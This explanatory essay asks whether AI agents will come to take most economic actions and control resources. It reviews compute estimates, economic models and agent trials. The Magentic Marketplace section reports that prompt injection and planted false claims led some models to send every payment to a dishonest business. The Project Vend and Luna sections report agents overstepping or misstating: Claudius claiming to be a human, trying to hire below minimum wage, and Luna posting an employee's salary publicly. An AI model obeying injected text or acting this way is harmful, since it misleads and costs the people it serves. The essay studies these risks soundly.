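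People are also tempted to make many attempts when each one is cheap. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, up 62% in a month, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000 worth. From the company's September figures, the investor Tomasz Tunguz estimated that 40 times the spending on computing had produced three times the work-hours. If so, machine actions can increase much faster than finished work.

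### How many agents can the chips run?

The number of agents equals the available computing power divided by what one agent needs. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, similarly defines its "digital workers" as the computing power allotted to a task divided by the amount the task requires.

The hard part of converting AI output into a number of human workers is deciding how many tokens equal a day's work. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI could generate about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute processes about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used far more tokens to do a day's worth of METR's tasks, and a calculation based on that usage gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the methods and estimated 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300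 million. These estimates cover only tasks that AI can already do.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which Clark co-wrote, gives a similar estimate that OpenAI's existing chips could run the equivalent of 2 to 200 million researchers. This assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an older forecast known for predicting fast progress, has a leading company running a million copies of its AI at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. That is equivalent to 50 million people, which is within the range for OpenAI's existing chips. However, the forecast assumes that the copies are superintelligent, which today's AI systems are not.

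Even 7 million workers is small compared with the world workforce, which is hundreds of times larger. That is a less serious limit on the number of actions, because one agent can take far more actions in a day than a person can.

Long tasks use up computing capacity fastest. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens all the Nvidia Blackwell chips in the world at the end of 2025 could generate if they ran one large open model. The total is 20 billion a second with short requests, but only 500 million with inputs of 128,000 tokens, which a coding agent easily accumulates. Capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and token use about tenfold. Use can't outgrow capacity indefinitely, so prices for the largest models would rise and companies would ration access, as Anthropic has already done by cutting quotas at busy times. Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to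 smaller models, which are improving fast, so a shortage might slow the most capable agents without much effect on the total number of machine actions. Epoch AI says it doesn't know how large the models behind current demand are.

### Permission and adoption

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats an agent's capability and its authority to act as separate quantities, because an agent can have either without the other. The paper reviewed research up to August 2026 and found better evidence that agents had gained new ways to act than that they finished work reliably, recovered from mistakes or stayed within their authority. People deciding whether to let an agent send payments therefore have little evidence to rely on.

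Clark gave an everyday example of missing permission in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)* (2025). When his baby bumps her head, he asks Claude about it while phoning the advice nurse. Claude's answer reassures him, but he can't pass it to his healthcare provider, and only a person there can get a prescription written.

Surveys of firms measure how many use AI, but *The Agentic Economy* (2026) cautions that using AI isn't the same as delegating to it. A firm whose receptionist drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one whose agents reorder the stock. The paper reports that 88% of organisations used AI in 2025, and that the share of firms using it has grown by about 27% a year in the European Union and 52% a year across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

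Adoption can be quick where everyone is keen. The average engineer at OpenAI did most of their AI work through Codex, the company's coding agent, by December 2025, and the legal, finance and recruiting staff followed around April 2026. By June, the heaviest 1% of users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day by using several agents at once. But OpenAI's staff work alongside the people who build the agents, an advantage few law firms have.

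The table applies the crossing model to each of these trends, assuming that the ratio of machine to human actions grows at the same rate as the trend.

| Trend | Source | Growth per year | Doubling time | From 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task agents can finish | METR | about 17-fold | 89 days | 1.6 years |
| Tokens processed | Epoch AI | about 10-fold | 3.6 months | 2 years |
| Capacity to run models | Epoch AI | 3.4-fold | 6.8 months | 3.8 years |
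| Firms using AI, OECD | *The Agentic Economy* | 52% | 20 months | 11 years |
| Firms using AI, EU | *The Agentic Economy* | 27% | 35 months | 19 years |

Tokens are probably the closest of these measures to actions, though an agent can generate thousands of them before it acts. The adoption rows are the loosest proxies, because a share of firms already well above 1% can't double 6.6 times without passing 100%.

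Task length, the trend people quote most, has no fixed relation to the number of actions. An agent that can handle a full day's job may take hundreds of steps on one request, but a better model may need fewer steps for the same job. An unreliable agent can also raise the machine share of actions by retrying everything, but this gives its owner good reason not to let it do anything important.

Even inside an AI company, faster work doesn't speed up results by the same amount. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at this so far, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's models were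 improving 1.9 times as fast as a year earlier. The staff may have overestimated their gains. But both figures could also be right if people worked 12 times faster on about half of what progress requires and no faster on the rest.

### Autonomous companies or slow diffusion?

Clark's most specific forecast about machines acting alone in the economy is for November 2027, when he expects autonomous companies with revenues of tens of millions of dollars. He expects companies that combine people and AI to earn hundreds of millions or even billions. One or two autonomous companies could fulfill the first forecast. They would show that people had given machines broad permission to act in a few places, but they would barely change the total for a large economy.

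The better argument for a fast crossing is that T could shrink. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all the work of AI research, each doubling in the quality of AI software might take only 76% as long as the one before. If the ratio of machine to human actions accelerated in the same way from a T of 12 months, the crossing would take 3.5 years instead of 6.6. The 76% figure depends on uncertain estimates of how much extra research effort yields, and Chan and colleagues note that shortages of computing power and data could prevent the acceleration. The figure also describes progress in software, and better models wouldn't necessarily lead a hospital's approval committee to meet more often.

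Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus on that kind of delay in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, getting people to adopt those products, and spreading them through the economy. Laboratories can speed up invention, but the later steps depend on how fast people, organisations and laws change. Electric motors did little for factories until owners rebuilt the factory floor and reorganised work around them, which took decades. Safety requirements slow adoption further where mistakes can injure or ruin someone, and a firm that remains liable for an agent's errors has reason to keep a person in charge.

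The comparison with electricity is weaker for agents that use the browsers, inboxes and payment systems people already have, just as crawlers could use the web without anyone rebuilding it. The argument is most convincing for consequential decisions, where someone has to grant permission and answer for the result, and least convincing for a plain count of events. Machines could therefore take most of the actions in an office years before they made most of its important decisions. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review in November that he wasn't surprised that the models did poorly on METR's open-ended tasks, Newsroom America reported.

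In his Oxford lecture, Clark argued that AI "cannot be treated as a normal technology" if it advances as he expects. Yet he had sounded rather like Narayanan and Kapoor when he spoke to Cowen in March 2025. He predicted that the American economy would be growing 3% to 5% a year in ten years, while Cowen said he kept hearing 20% and 30%. Clark thought the fast-moving part of the economy would be small at first and that sectors such as healthcare would adopt AI slowly. He was even more cautious about the physical world, where AI developers kept meeting "10,000 problems that they thought were paper cuts", and cited a robot hand that succeeded only 60% of the time. But Clark also said that he had consistently underestimated AI progress and might be doing so again.

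Fourteen months later, he predicted a boom "the likes of which we have never seen", but this time he gave no growth rate. He now expects two-legged robots to begin useful work alongside tradespeople in April 2028.

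## Does control over resources follow from taking most of the actions?

Machines can take most of the actions in a domain without gaining much control over its resources. Control depends on whether machines commit resources, and on how much choice people leave them when they do.

An argument for Clark's view that resource allocation will follow the switch in actions would run roughly like this:

1. Agents take most of the actions in a domain.
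2. Those actions commit money, labour, goods or computing power.
3. People neither specify most of the commitments beforehand nor reverse them afterwards.
4. Therefore agents settle the allocation in that domain.

If the second premise means only that some of the actions commit resources, agents may still commit very few resources. The agent that shopped for headphones made nearly all the page requests, but its user decided whether to spend the $80. An agent that places most of a firm's orders may also spend little if those orders are all for stationery.

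The conclusion that agents control resources follows only if they make most of the commitments, measured by value, and people leave the choices to them. If both are true, the argument doesn't depend on who looked things up or who took most of the actions.

### Procurement, investment and cloud computing

In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to spread first in markets where people already pay someone to act for them. They list business procurement and investment decisions among the likely cases.

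When a hospital's software agent places an order, it commits the hospital's money, but it may have little control over how that money is spent. If the purchasing manager has signed a three-year contract with a glove supplier at a fixed price, the agent decides only how many boxes arrive and when. If the agent also picks the supplier, it decides which firm gets the money. A person can cancel an order before the gloves leave the warehouse, but only if someone notices it in time.

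In investment, a program may place every order for an index fund, which copies a published list of shares. The list determines what the fund holds, so the program controls little beyond the timing of trades, and the third premise fails. A program that picks companies using its own forecasts has far more control. Investors may still limit it, for example by requiring that shares make up between 55% and 65% of the fund. The program then decides which companies to invest in but can move only a tenth of the fund between shares and other assets. Investors can sell what it bought, but only at the market price at that time.

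Cloud computing comes closest to satisfying all three premises. Providers rent out computers by the hour or the second, and when a customer's website gets busy, software rents more of them without human approval. If the rule is to add a computer when the load passes 70%, the software works like the thermostat, and the rental counts as machine-executed. The provider's scheduling software has more choice, since it selects which of thousands of computers runs each job and which jobs wait. People could hardly check these decisions one by one, but they set the spending caps and priorities. Executives also negotiate who gets large blocks of scarce chips and decide how many data centres to build.

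In all these cases, agents allocate resources within limits that people set. One way to gauge an agent's control is by how much the allocation could have differed had the agent chosen otherwise within those limits. The index fund's holdings could hardly have differed, while the fund that relies on forecasts could have held almost entirely different companies.

### Hasn't control always been delegated?

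People can keep most of the control while taking few of the actions, because a few large decisions often matter more than thousands of small ones. Suppose the hospital's agents place 9,800 orders a year averaging $200, and prepare another 200, averaging $20,000, for a manager to approve. The manager reviews 2% of the orders but 67% of the spending. This is a good reason not to infer control from a count of actions. But the manager's share of the spending will fall if the approval threshold rises, and a busy manager has good reason to raise it.

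Another objection is that nobody controls a market's allocation even now. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central planner could allocate a society's resources well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. Prices let them coordinate without pooling what they know. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why. If no person decides how much tin each factory gets, agents can't take that decision away from anyone.

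Hayek's argument shows that it can be a mistake to ask who controls allocation in a whole market. But people still influence a market through what they buy and refuse to buy, and this influence can weaken when agents buy for them. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes two harms that can result when agents misunderstand their users. A user may get the wrong goods at the going prices, and if enough agents make similar mistakes, prices may stop reflecting what people want.

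Agents' mistakes are more likely to distort prices when many agents share them. Suppose a million agents each misjudge what a bag of coffee is worth to their user, typically by a dollar. If the errors are independent and as often too high as too low, they nearly cancel, and the average is off by about a tenth of a cent. If half the agents run on a model that overvalues the coffee by a dollar, the average is off by 50 cents, and adding more buyers doesn't help. Hadfield and Koh note that a third party might also manipulate the agents' choices. But they cite a model by Dai and Koh in which distorted demand lowers market prices enough to leave buyers better off despite the agents' mistakes.

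The scattered knowledge that Hayek described must now also reach the agent. Shahidi and colleagues report an experiment in which online workers described the jobs they liked in a few sentences. A language model used these descriptions to rank a large set of jobs, and its ranking was more accurate than people's own rankings of smaller sets. What people want in a partner or a close colleague is harder to put into words. In a model by Annie Liang, which Hadfield and Koh describe, AI copies of people search an unlimited pool of candidates. When enough traits matter, even small errors in the copies leave people worse off than if they had met two candidates in person.

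A third objection is that people can hand over decisions and still own the resources. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described how shareholders in large American companies had become so numerous and scattered that managers ran the companies largely without them. The shareholders still had a claim on the profits and could sell their shares. If owners could hand decisions to managers for a century and remain owners, perhaps they can also hand decisions to software.

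This precedent shows that owners can leave decisions to others for a long time without losing their property, but not that they keep control. Berle and Means thought owners had largely lost control, and worried about whose interests the managers would serve. Owners also rely on safeguards that suit human managers, such as dismissal, bonuses, lawsuits and prison.

### What changes when the delegate is software?

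A board that meets once a month can review a human buyer's larger contracts. An agent that places one order a minute places about 43,000 between meetings. The board can set a budget in advance and read a summary afterwards, but it can't follow the buying as it happens.

A company can also run many branches with copies of one agent, whereas a good branch manager can run only one or two. Economists have long argued that the difficulty of coordinating and supervising people limits how large firms can grow, and Hadfield and Koh think agents could make both tasks easier. They cite a model in which, as coordination costs fall, a few large firms operating across many industries abruptly replace many specialised ones. Copying also spreads mistakes. If an agent tends to order too much fish, stock may spoil in a thousand shops rather than the one shop a human manager would affect, including competitors'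 shops that rent the same model.

Managers sometimes shirk or favour their friends. Software has no built-in dislike of work, so it may be the better delegate in that respect. But developers can't fully specify what a model should pursue, just as a contract can't cover every situation, so an owner can't be sure what the model is optimising.

Software also has no savings to lose and can't go to prison. Hadfield and Koh suggest that the law could require every agent to be registered to a person or company who is responsible for whatever it does. But courts rarely hold people liable for what they couldn't foresee or prevent, and someone who gives an agent an instruction as broad as "make $1 million" won't foresee many of the things it does.

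Owners may nevertheless find it efficient to give software the last word. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong in which each decision-maker in a chain may correct an error or add one. The best order depends on a score:

**score = chance of correcting an error / chance of introducing one**

The decider with the highest score should go last, where the score is the percentage of errors corrected divided by the percentage of sound decisions spoiled. Suppose a person corrects 60% of errors and spoils 5% of sound decisions, for a score of 12, while an agent corrects 40% and spoils 10%, for a score of 4. The person should then decide last. If a better agent corrects 60% and spoils only 2%, its score is 30, and the order reverses. The model assumes that there is a right answer, which is reasonable for checking an invoice but much less so for choosing between a new scanner and three more nurses,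 where people disagree about what the hospital's priorities should be.

### Cheaper searching, bargaining and contracting

It costs money to find a supplier, agree on terms and make sure the supplier keeps to them. Economists call these transaction costs. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that they explain why firms exist, since a company may find it cheaper to employ a translator than to hire one for every letter. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to do much of this searching and negotiating at very low cost, which would change what companies make themselves and what they buy.

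AI agents might lead companies to buy more from outside firms or to keep more work in-house. Suppose a company can do a job in-house for $100 plus $20 of coordination costs, or pay an outside firm $90 plus $40 of transaction costs. It does the job in-house, because that costs $120 rather than $130. If agents cut coordination and transaction costs to $10 each, buying becomes cheaper, at $100 against $110. If they cut coordination costs to $5 but transaction costs only to $30, the job stays in-house, at $105 against $120. Shahidi and colleagues emphasise the savings in markets, while Hadfield and Koh emphasise those inside firms, so their arguments support different predictions about who will allocate resources.

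Agents would also bargain differently, because they can wait more easily. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an agent starting to negotiate a summer 2027 rental in January 2026. Agents could also compare phone contracts properly, which would hurt companies that profit when customers misjudge how much they will use. Shahidi and colleagues are cautious about prices in general. Many economists once expected the internet to make shops charge the same price for the same thing, but sellers made comparison difficult and prices continued to vary.

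Making actions easier can even make allocation worse. When tailoring a job application takes no effort, people send many more applications, and employers struggle to find the right candidate. It makes sense for each applicant to use an agent, but the labour market may then match people to jobs less well. Machine actions would rise steeply, while employers might hire no more people than before.

Decision rights need not move as soon as agents start doing tasks. Shahidi and colleagues expect companies to begin by giving agents individual tasks within existing procedures, leaving the same people in charge. Later, agents would take over the routine steps, and companies would eventually redesign the procedures around the agents.

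### Who owns the ground between agents?

Some of the control that appears to pass to machines may pass to other people. Shahidi and colleagues contrast an agent that a customer brings with one that a platform lends, which they call a "bowling-shoe" agent. A shop's agent may be convenient and know the stock well, but it can steer customers towards whatever earns the shop most. If it picks the shop's own brand of kettle for a customer, the log will record the choice as the machine's, although the shop's managers may have decided which brand to favour.

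Customers could avoid this by using their own agents, if the shop lets those agents in. The shop might slow them down, withhold information from them or eventually deal only with agents it runs itself. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) expect cloud companies, banks and large software platforms to have similar power, because agents need access to their systems to do anything useful. They also point out that people will differ in whether they have an agent, how good it is and how many they can run. A landlord with a thousand capable agents will have more influence over the rent than a tenant with one free agent, even though both use AI.

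Agents could instead weaken platforms by going straight to sellers. A customer who relies on an online marketplace to find a plumber might not need it if an agent can contact every plumber in town. Whether agents weaken platforms depends largely on whether they can carry a customer's information and preferences from one service to another.

### Can people keep the income without the control?

Income and control are separate. The heir to a trust fund may receive all its income while trustees decide every investment, and a competition regulator on an ordinary salary may block a merger worth billions. Economic models of advanced AI mostly concern income, particularly the share that would go to workers if machines could do all their work. They do not specify who would make the decisions.

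Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, sets out one of the clearest models. (He sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) People or computers can do each kind of work, so the amount done is

**work = human labour + computing power / α**

where α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human labour. Restrepo makes two main assumptions. AI eventually becomes able to do every kind of work at some finite α, and computing power grows without limit. Physical work counts too, on the assumption that computers can control the necessary machinery.

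He then separates work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and delivering goods, from work that can stay fixed while the economy grows, possibly including hospitality and the arts. In the long run AI does all the essential kinds, though people may work alongside it. Suppose for simplicity that all work is essential. Let Q be the available computing power and H the computing power needed to replicate everyone's labour. Output becomes proportional to Q + H, and

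**labour's share of income = H / (Q + H)**

If H and Q are both 100, workers get half of all income. When Q reaches 900 they get 10%, and when it reaches 9,900 they get 1%. Their wages haven't fallen in this example, because each worker still saves the same amount of computing power. But the economy has grown fifty-fold, and nearly all the new income has gone to the owners of computers.

Restrepo also concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. He acknowledges that this argument weakens if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for land or energy. In *Discussion*, a response to his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less confident about workers' gains. They add that material shortages could limit growth and that computing power may not keep growing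 as he assumes, because improvements in chips have slowed.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, simulates how AI could affect wages and growth, starting with workers receiving 66% of income. If AI becomes able to do every task within 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before AI reaches that point. If it happens within 5 years, wages collapse after about three. Economic growth eventually reaches 18% a year in the 20-year scenario, compared with about 2% under business as usual.

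All these results depend on AI being able to do the essential work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes only that assumption. If only people can do some essential physical job, and output depends on physical work with a fixed exponent β, labour's share of income settles at β instead of zero. With β at 0.3, workers would keep 30% of income regardless of the number of computers.

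People might instead keep the job of checking AI's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues, against Restrepo, that the real limit on growth is the cost of human verification. Without verification, agents would produce work that looks valuable but damages the economy, so people would still be needed to direct the work, check it and answer for it. They would then keep control as well as income. But this requires people to stay better than AI at checking, which Restrepo's first assumption rules out.

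Ownership also does not ensure that people decide much. Restrepo lists decision making among the kinds of work that growth may depend on, and in his model AI would eventually do that work. People could own every computer and receive virtually all the income while AI systems chose what to build, whom to supply and where to invest. The owners could in principle change the systems' instructions, but in practice they might be like small shareholders who collect dividends and don't vote. Their wealth could also bring political influence, and Thompson and colleagues worry that the shareholders of AI companies might acquire an overwhelming amount of it.

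### An economy without people

In *Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2018), the economist Korinek treats both people and machines as entities that use up resources and supply labour. People need food, and machines need electricity. He uses this framework to argue that a "machine-only" economy is feasible.

In *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), Korinek argues that machines can produce for other machines, so it is a fallacy to think that nobody would buy anything. Suppose 100 machines mine the ore, generate the power and build 15 new machines a year while 5 wear out. Their number grows by 10% in the first year without any human customers. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) similarly argues that demand in an economy without people would come almost entirely from firms' investment. It adds that firms pursuing their own growth wouldn't necessarily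 maximise the growth of the whole economy.

The owners of the same 100 machines could instead keep the number constant and use the spare capacity to make food and houses for people. Which happens depends on property rights. In Korinek's best case for people, machines receive only what they need to keep running, while people get their wages and all the rents from scarce resources. He interprets this as people owning everything, including the machines. An economy can run for machines only if the machines, or firms that no person effectively controls, can keep the surplus and reinvest it.

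People could lose some of that surplus even if they held legal title to everything. Korinek suggests that sufficiently intelligent machines might collect "agency rents", the extra a delegate can take because its owner can't watch it closely, as when a manager flies on the company jet at weekends. Korinek once told the Darden School of Business, in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, that technology companies such as Google and Facebook were the most tangible examples of artificially intelligent agents. But they are poor examples of machines keeping a surplus, since people run both companies and shareholders can claim the profits.

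Machines could also acquire property more directly. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes agents that own assets and hold digital wallets independently of any human operator. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) considers services, such as an automated newsletter, that could collect payments and run indefinitely without human oversight. Hadfield and Koh raise legal personhood for agents so that people harmed by an agent could sue it. The agent would need its own assets for a court to seize, so making agents accountable in this way would also make them owners.

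Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which people lose out through ordinary prices. Machines can make either consumer goods or copies of themselves, and some "mutant" machines multiply unusually fast. Nobody can reliably tell the mutants from machines that work properly, so the mutants take over, and human consumption falls to zero in every stable outcome. If that is right, owning machines would protect people only if they could also tell what the machines were producing and for whom.

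## How do AI agents perform when they buy, sell and run a business?

AI agents can haggle over second-hand goods well enough to satisfy most of the people they represent, but they are much worse at running a shop. With a lot of human help, one agent stopped a small chain of office vending machines from losing money. A boutique and a café that agents have managed since April 2026 were both still losing money in the latest published figures. The agents in these trials chose what to buy, what to charge and whose offer to take, so the results give some idea of who gains when machines make such choices.

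### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic set up a market for its San Francisco staff, similar to classified ads, in which AI agents did all the trading (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Claude first interviewed 69 volunteers for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, what prices they had in mind and how they liked to bargain. Each person's answers became the instructions for an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then posted adverts and made one another offers on Slack, the company's messaging system. No agent checked with its owner before agreeing to a deal, an arrangement that Anthropic doesn't recommend outside an experiment.

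The agents listed more than 500 items and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the staff met to swap the goods. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), people rated the deals at about 4, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues at the company that makes the agents, so other people might be less satisfied. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had correctly inferred his taste from a short interview, but he would have stopped the purchase if anyone had asked him.

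At the same time, Anthropic ran a second experiment without telling the volunteers. It held the market four times in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest, instead. Only one of the all-Opus runs was real, and nobody knew which until after a survey. The table compares the two models' results. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model made no difference.

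| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 less | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The median price was $12, so a difference of $2.50 is large. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic warns that the price effects may be overstated, because the agents chose which deals to pursue and Opus may have found better opportunities.

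If the buyer and the seller both switch from Haiku to Opus, the two price effects nearly cancel. The seller's switch raises the price by $2.68 and the buyer's lowers it by $2.45, a net rise of 23 cents. Most of what a better agent gained on price therefore came from the person on the other side. The extra deals that Opus agents made may also have come at other people's expense. The four runs produced 782 deals, with 186 in the real run, where everyone had Opus, and an average of 199 in the three that didn't count. About half the staff had Haiku in two of those three runs, so weaker agents don't appear to have reduced the total amount of trade. These totals are only rough evidence, but they suggest that Opus users took some deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made.

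If larger markets work the same way, people will have to pay for a strong agent to avoid losing to others who have one. Sharp and colleagues worried about unequal agents in general terms, and here the disadvantage was about $2.50 a deal.

Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker agent didn't notice the difference, but the evidence is mixed. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 ranked the Opus results higher and 11 the Haiku results. The usual statistical test would have detected a difference only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so it could easily have missed a moderate preference. The fairness ratings are more convincing, at 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals. The volunteers also saw the results of all four runs before answering, whereas an ordinary customer who sells a bike for $38 never finds out that another agent would have got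 $65.

Instructions about how to bargain made little difference. Sellers who wanted their agents to be aggressive got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from setting asking prices about $26 higher than other sellers did. They may also have had better items to sell. Aggressive buyers paid no less than polite ones. This counts against the idea that people can keep indirect control by telling an agent how to behave, since the choice of model affected the outcome more than instructions about tactics did. However, Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra found in 2025 that how people prompted their agents did affect the results.

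### What sways a shopping agent?

Nobody in Project Deal was trying very hard to mislead the agents, but online shops use badges, rankings and low-stock warnings to influence customers. It is hard to tell from ordinary purchases whether an agent chose a product because of its badge, since better products tend to earn badges. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shopping page with eight products. They made 500 versions of the page for each type of product, randomly shuffling the order, assigning "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and low-stock labels, and slightly altering prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Because the labels had nothing to do with quality, if an agent chooses products more often when they carry a label, the label must be the reason.

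Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, ran similar tests in a simulated market with agents on both sides. Most of the team worked at Microsoft. They invented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer might want a plate of crispy flautas from somewhere with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches for restaurants, messages some of them, receives offers from their agents and pays for one. It then gets a score:

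**utility = value × fit − price**

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any, and value is twice the average price of the items. Suppose the flautas cost $11 on average, so their value is $22. An agent that pays $10 at a restaurant with everything the customer asked for scores 12. If it pays $9 at a restaurant without the live music the customer asked for, it scores −9, which is worse than buying nothing.

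When the agents received a list of the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves. The leading models still did better than buying from the cheapest business that sold the right items, but they didn't do better than choosing at random among businesses that met every requirement.

Showing the agents more options made their choices worse. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the total score fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (which ran with minimal reasoning) and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. These agents used the extra information poorly, whereas economists who expect agents to make markets work better by making search almost effortless assume that agents will use it well.

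The order of the search results had little effect on the leading models. When the results listed three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the first, second and third about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the restaurant listed third 57% of the time.

The order in which offers arrived mattered much more. Every model favoured the first offer, accepting it between 60% and 100% of the time, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the business that replies first, though it was smaller for some models. GPT-4.1, for example, chose the first contractor 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a 4.5-fold advantage. An agent that never waits can't know whether a later offer is better, though taking the first does no harm if none is. A restaurant competing for such customers should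 therefore spend money on replying faster before it spends on better food.

Businesses could also gain by lying. The researchers planted false claims in some descriptions, including fake awards, invented reviews and warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants. They also tried prompt injection, hiding text that looks like instructions to the agent. Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two small open models were more vulnerable, and prompt injection often led them to send every payment to the dishonest business. Both customers' protection from fraud and the prices they got therefore depended on the choice of model.

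All these models are now at least a year old, so the exact percentages are out of date. Resistance to manipulation was clearly improving even then, as GPT-4o, the oldest of the large models tested, was among the easiest to fool. The preference for the first offer may be more persistent. Sonnet 4.5, the hardest model to manipulate, still accepted the first offer every time in some tests.

### Project Vend

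Running a business is harder than shopping because mistakes build up over months. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop from a small fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. It lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

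Newer models have improved on that result. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius ran on Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. It expanded to New York and London, and money-losing weeks became rare.

The better models were only one reason Claudius improved. Anthropic also gave it a stock system that showed what it had paid for each item, and a web browser for comparing suppliers. Anthropic made the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which raised its prices and lengthened its delivery estimates. Anthropic considers such procedures among the most effective changes it made.

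A less successful change was to give Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash that ran on the same underlying model. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved about eight requests to treat customers leniently for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. The two agents also sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money despite Cash's management.

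People still did much of the work, such as delivering goods and filling shelves, and they kept direct control over purchases. Claudius could choose a supplier but had to ask a person to pay each time. Staff also caught several mistakes that could have been serious in a larger business. The agents were ready to agree a fixed price for a future delivery of onions until someone pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a colleague as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. After a muddled vote on what to name the chief executive, Claudius announced that a member of staff had won the job, and the people running the experiment had to step in.

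### A shop and a café

In 2026, Andon Labs gave its agents much more freedom. Its founders signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco at $7,500 a month, and the company gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna, which runs on Claude models, had to open the shop and make a profit. It chose the goods, prices and logo, and held about 20 job interviews before hiring two people. The founders helped with permits. They told Business Insider they didn't expect the shop to be lucrative, as SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports, though Luna predicted a profit within three months.

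The shop is still losing money, but reports disagree on how much. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reported a loss of $62,000 after four months. By contrast, etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reported that a little over $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left after five months, a loss of less than $40,000. One publication may have confused the money lost with the money remaining, or only the larger loss may include the cost of running the AI, which etailment put at about $20,000.

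By the same account, sales came to about $20,000, roughly what Andon Labs paid Anthropic for the model. Five months' rent alone is $37,500. A human manager might well have lost money too in a new shop with that rent, but no one ran a similar shop with one for comparison.

Some of Luna's mistakes clearly cost money. It charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. It ordered too many candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). It failed to schedule anyone for opening day, and later approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop. It also posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel. Entrepreneur reported that one worker told The New York Times she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things.

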